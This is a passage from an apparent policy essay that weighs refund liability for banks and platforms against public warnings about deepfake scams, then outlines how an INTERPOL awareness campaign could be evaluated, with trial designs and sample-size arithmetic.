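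Refunds also have drawbacks. All customers pay for them through higher charges, and some people may take less care if they expect their money back. Dishonest customers can claim refunds for scams that never happened. A bank that must pay for every mistake may also delay or refuse genuine payments, which would harm a family that urgently needs money for a real emergency.

The training studies support the case for making companies liable. After repeated tests and lessons, most of the hospital's staff still clicked at least once, and the university records suggest that some people are persistently more susceptible. Relying on vigilance leaves those people at risk of losing their savings. Scammers also try to frighten and isolate their victims, so it is unfair to expect victims to use good judgement at that moment.

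Banks and platforms can learn from many deepfake scams, whereas most victims encounter only one. A receiving bank can notice that a student's account has suddenly received large sums from four pensioners. A platform can see that one advertiser is running ads with the same fake officer under 20 names, but it earns money from each ad. Companies have less reason to spend money on detecting scams if they don't share the losses. Refunds also seem unlikely to make many people careless, because being scammed is an ordeal even for those who get their money back, and an exception for gross negligence deals with the worst cases.

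These arguments conflict over who pays, but warnings and company duties can be combined. A bank's delay is most useful if the customer uses it to call the grandson, and a customer who has seen a warning is more likely to answer the bank's questions honestly. However, governments or companies might use a cheap campaign as an excuse for not doing more. Having warned the public is a poor reason to refuse a refund, because the best trials find that warnings of this general kind change behaviour only slightly.

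### What an evaluation would measure

INTERPOL does not appear to have published any figures on how many people the October campaign reached, or an evaluation of its effects. The campaign launched only weeks ago, so it is too early to evaluate lasting effects. Viewing figures would already be possible, and they would be more informative if they showed how many people watched to the end, broken down by country and age.

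A randomized trial could test whether people learn anything from INTERPOL's videos, which view counts do not measure. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to watch either those videos or unrelated ones, then give them a simulated scam call several weeks later at an unexpected time. They would record how many volunteers agreed to pay and how many called back first. They would also need to make genuine unusual requests to see whether the videos led people to reject those too.

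The necessary number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For the usual standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the share who pay without the warning and *p*₂ the share who pay with it. To detect a fall of an eighth, from 36 to 31.5 per cent, researchers would need about 1,700 people per group. That is expensive but feasible.

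Real losses are much harder to study, because few people get such a call in any year. If 36 in 100,000 people would otherwise lose money and the warning prevents an eighth of those losses, a trial would need about 2.6 million people in each group to detect the difference. Only governments, large banks or platforms could run such a trial, for example by showing the videos in randomly chosen regions first and in the others months later. Differences between regions would increase the number of people needed.

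Such a study should not rely on police reports alone. A good campaign encourages victims to come forward, so recorded fraud could rise even as actual fraud falls. Banks' records of disputed payments and a survey of the public in both sets of regions would help distinguish changes in fraud from changes in reporting. The time between payment and report is also worth measuring, because a campaign that fails to prevent a payment can still help police freeze the money if it leads victims to report sooner.
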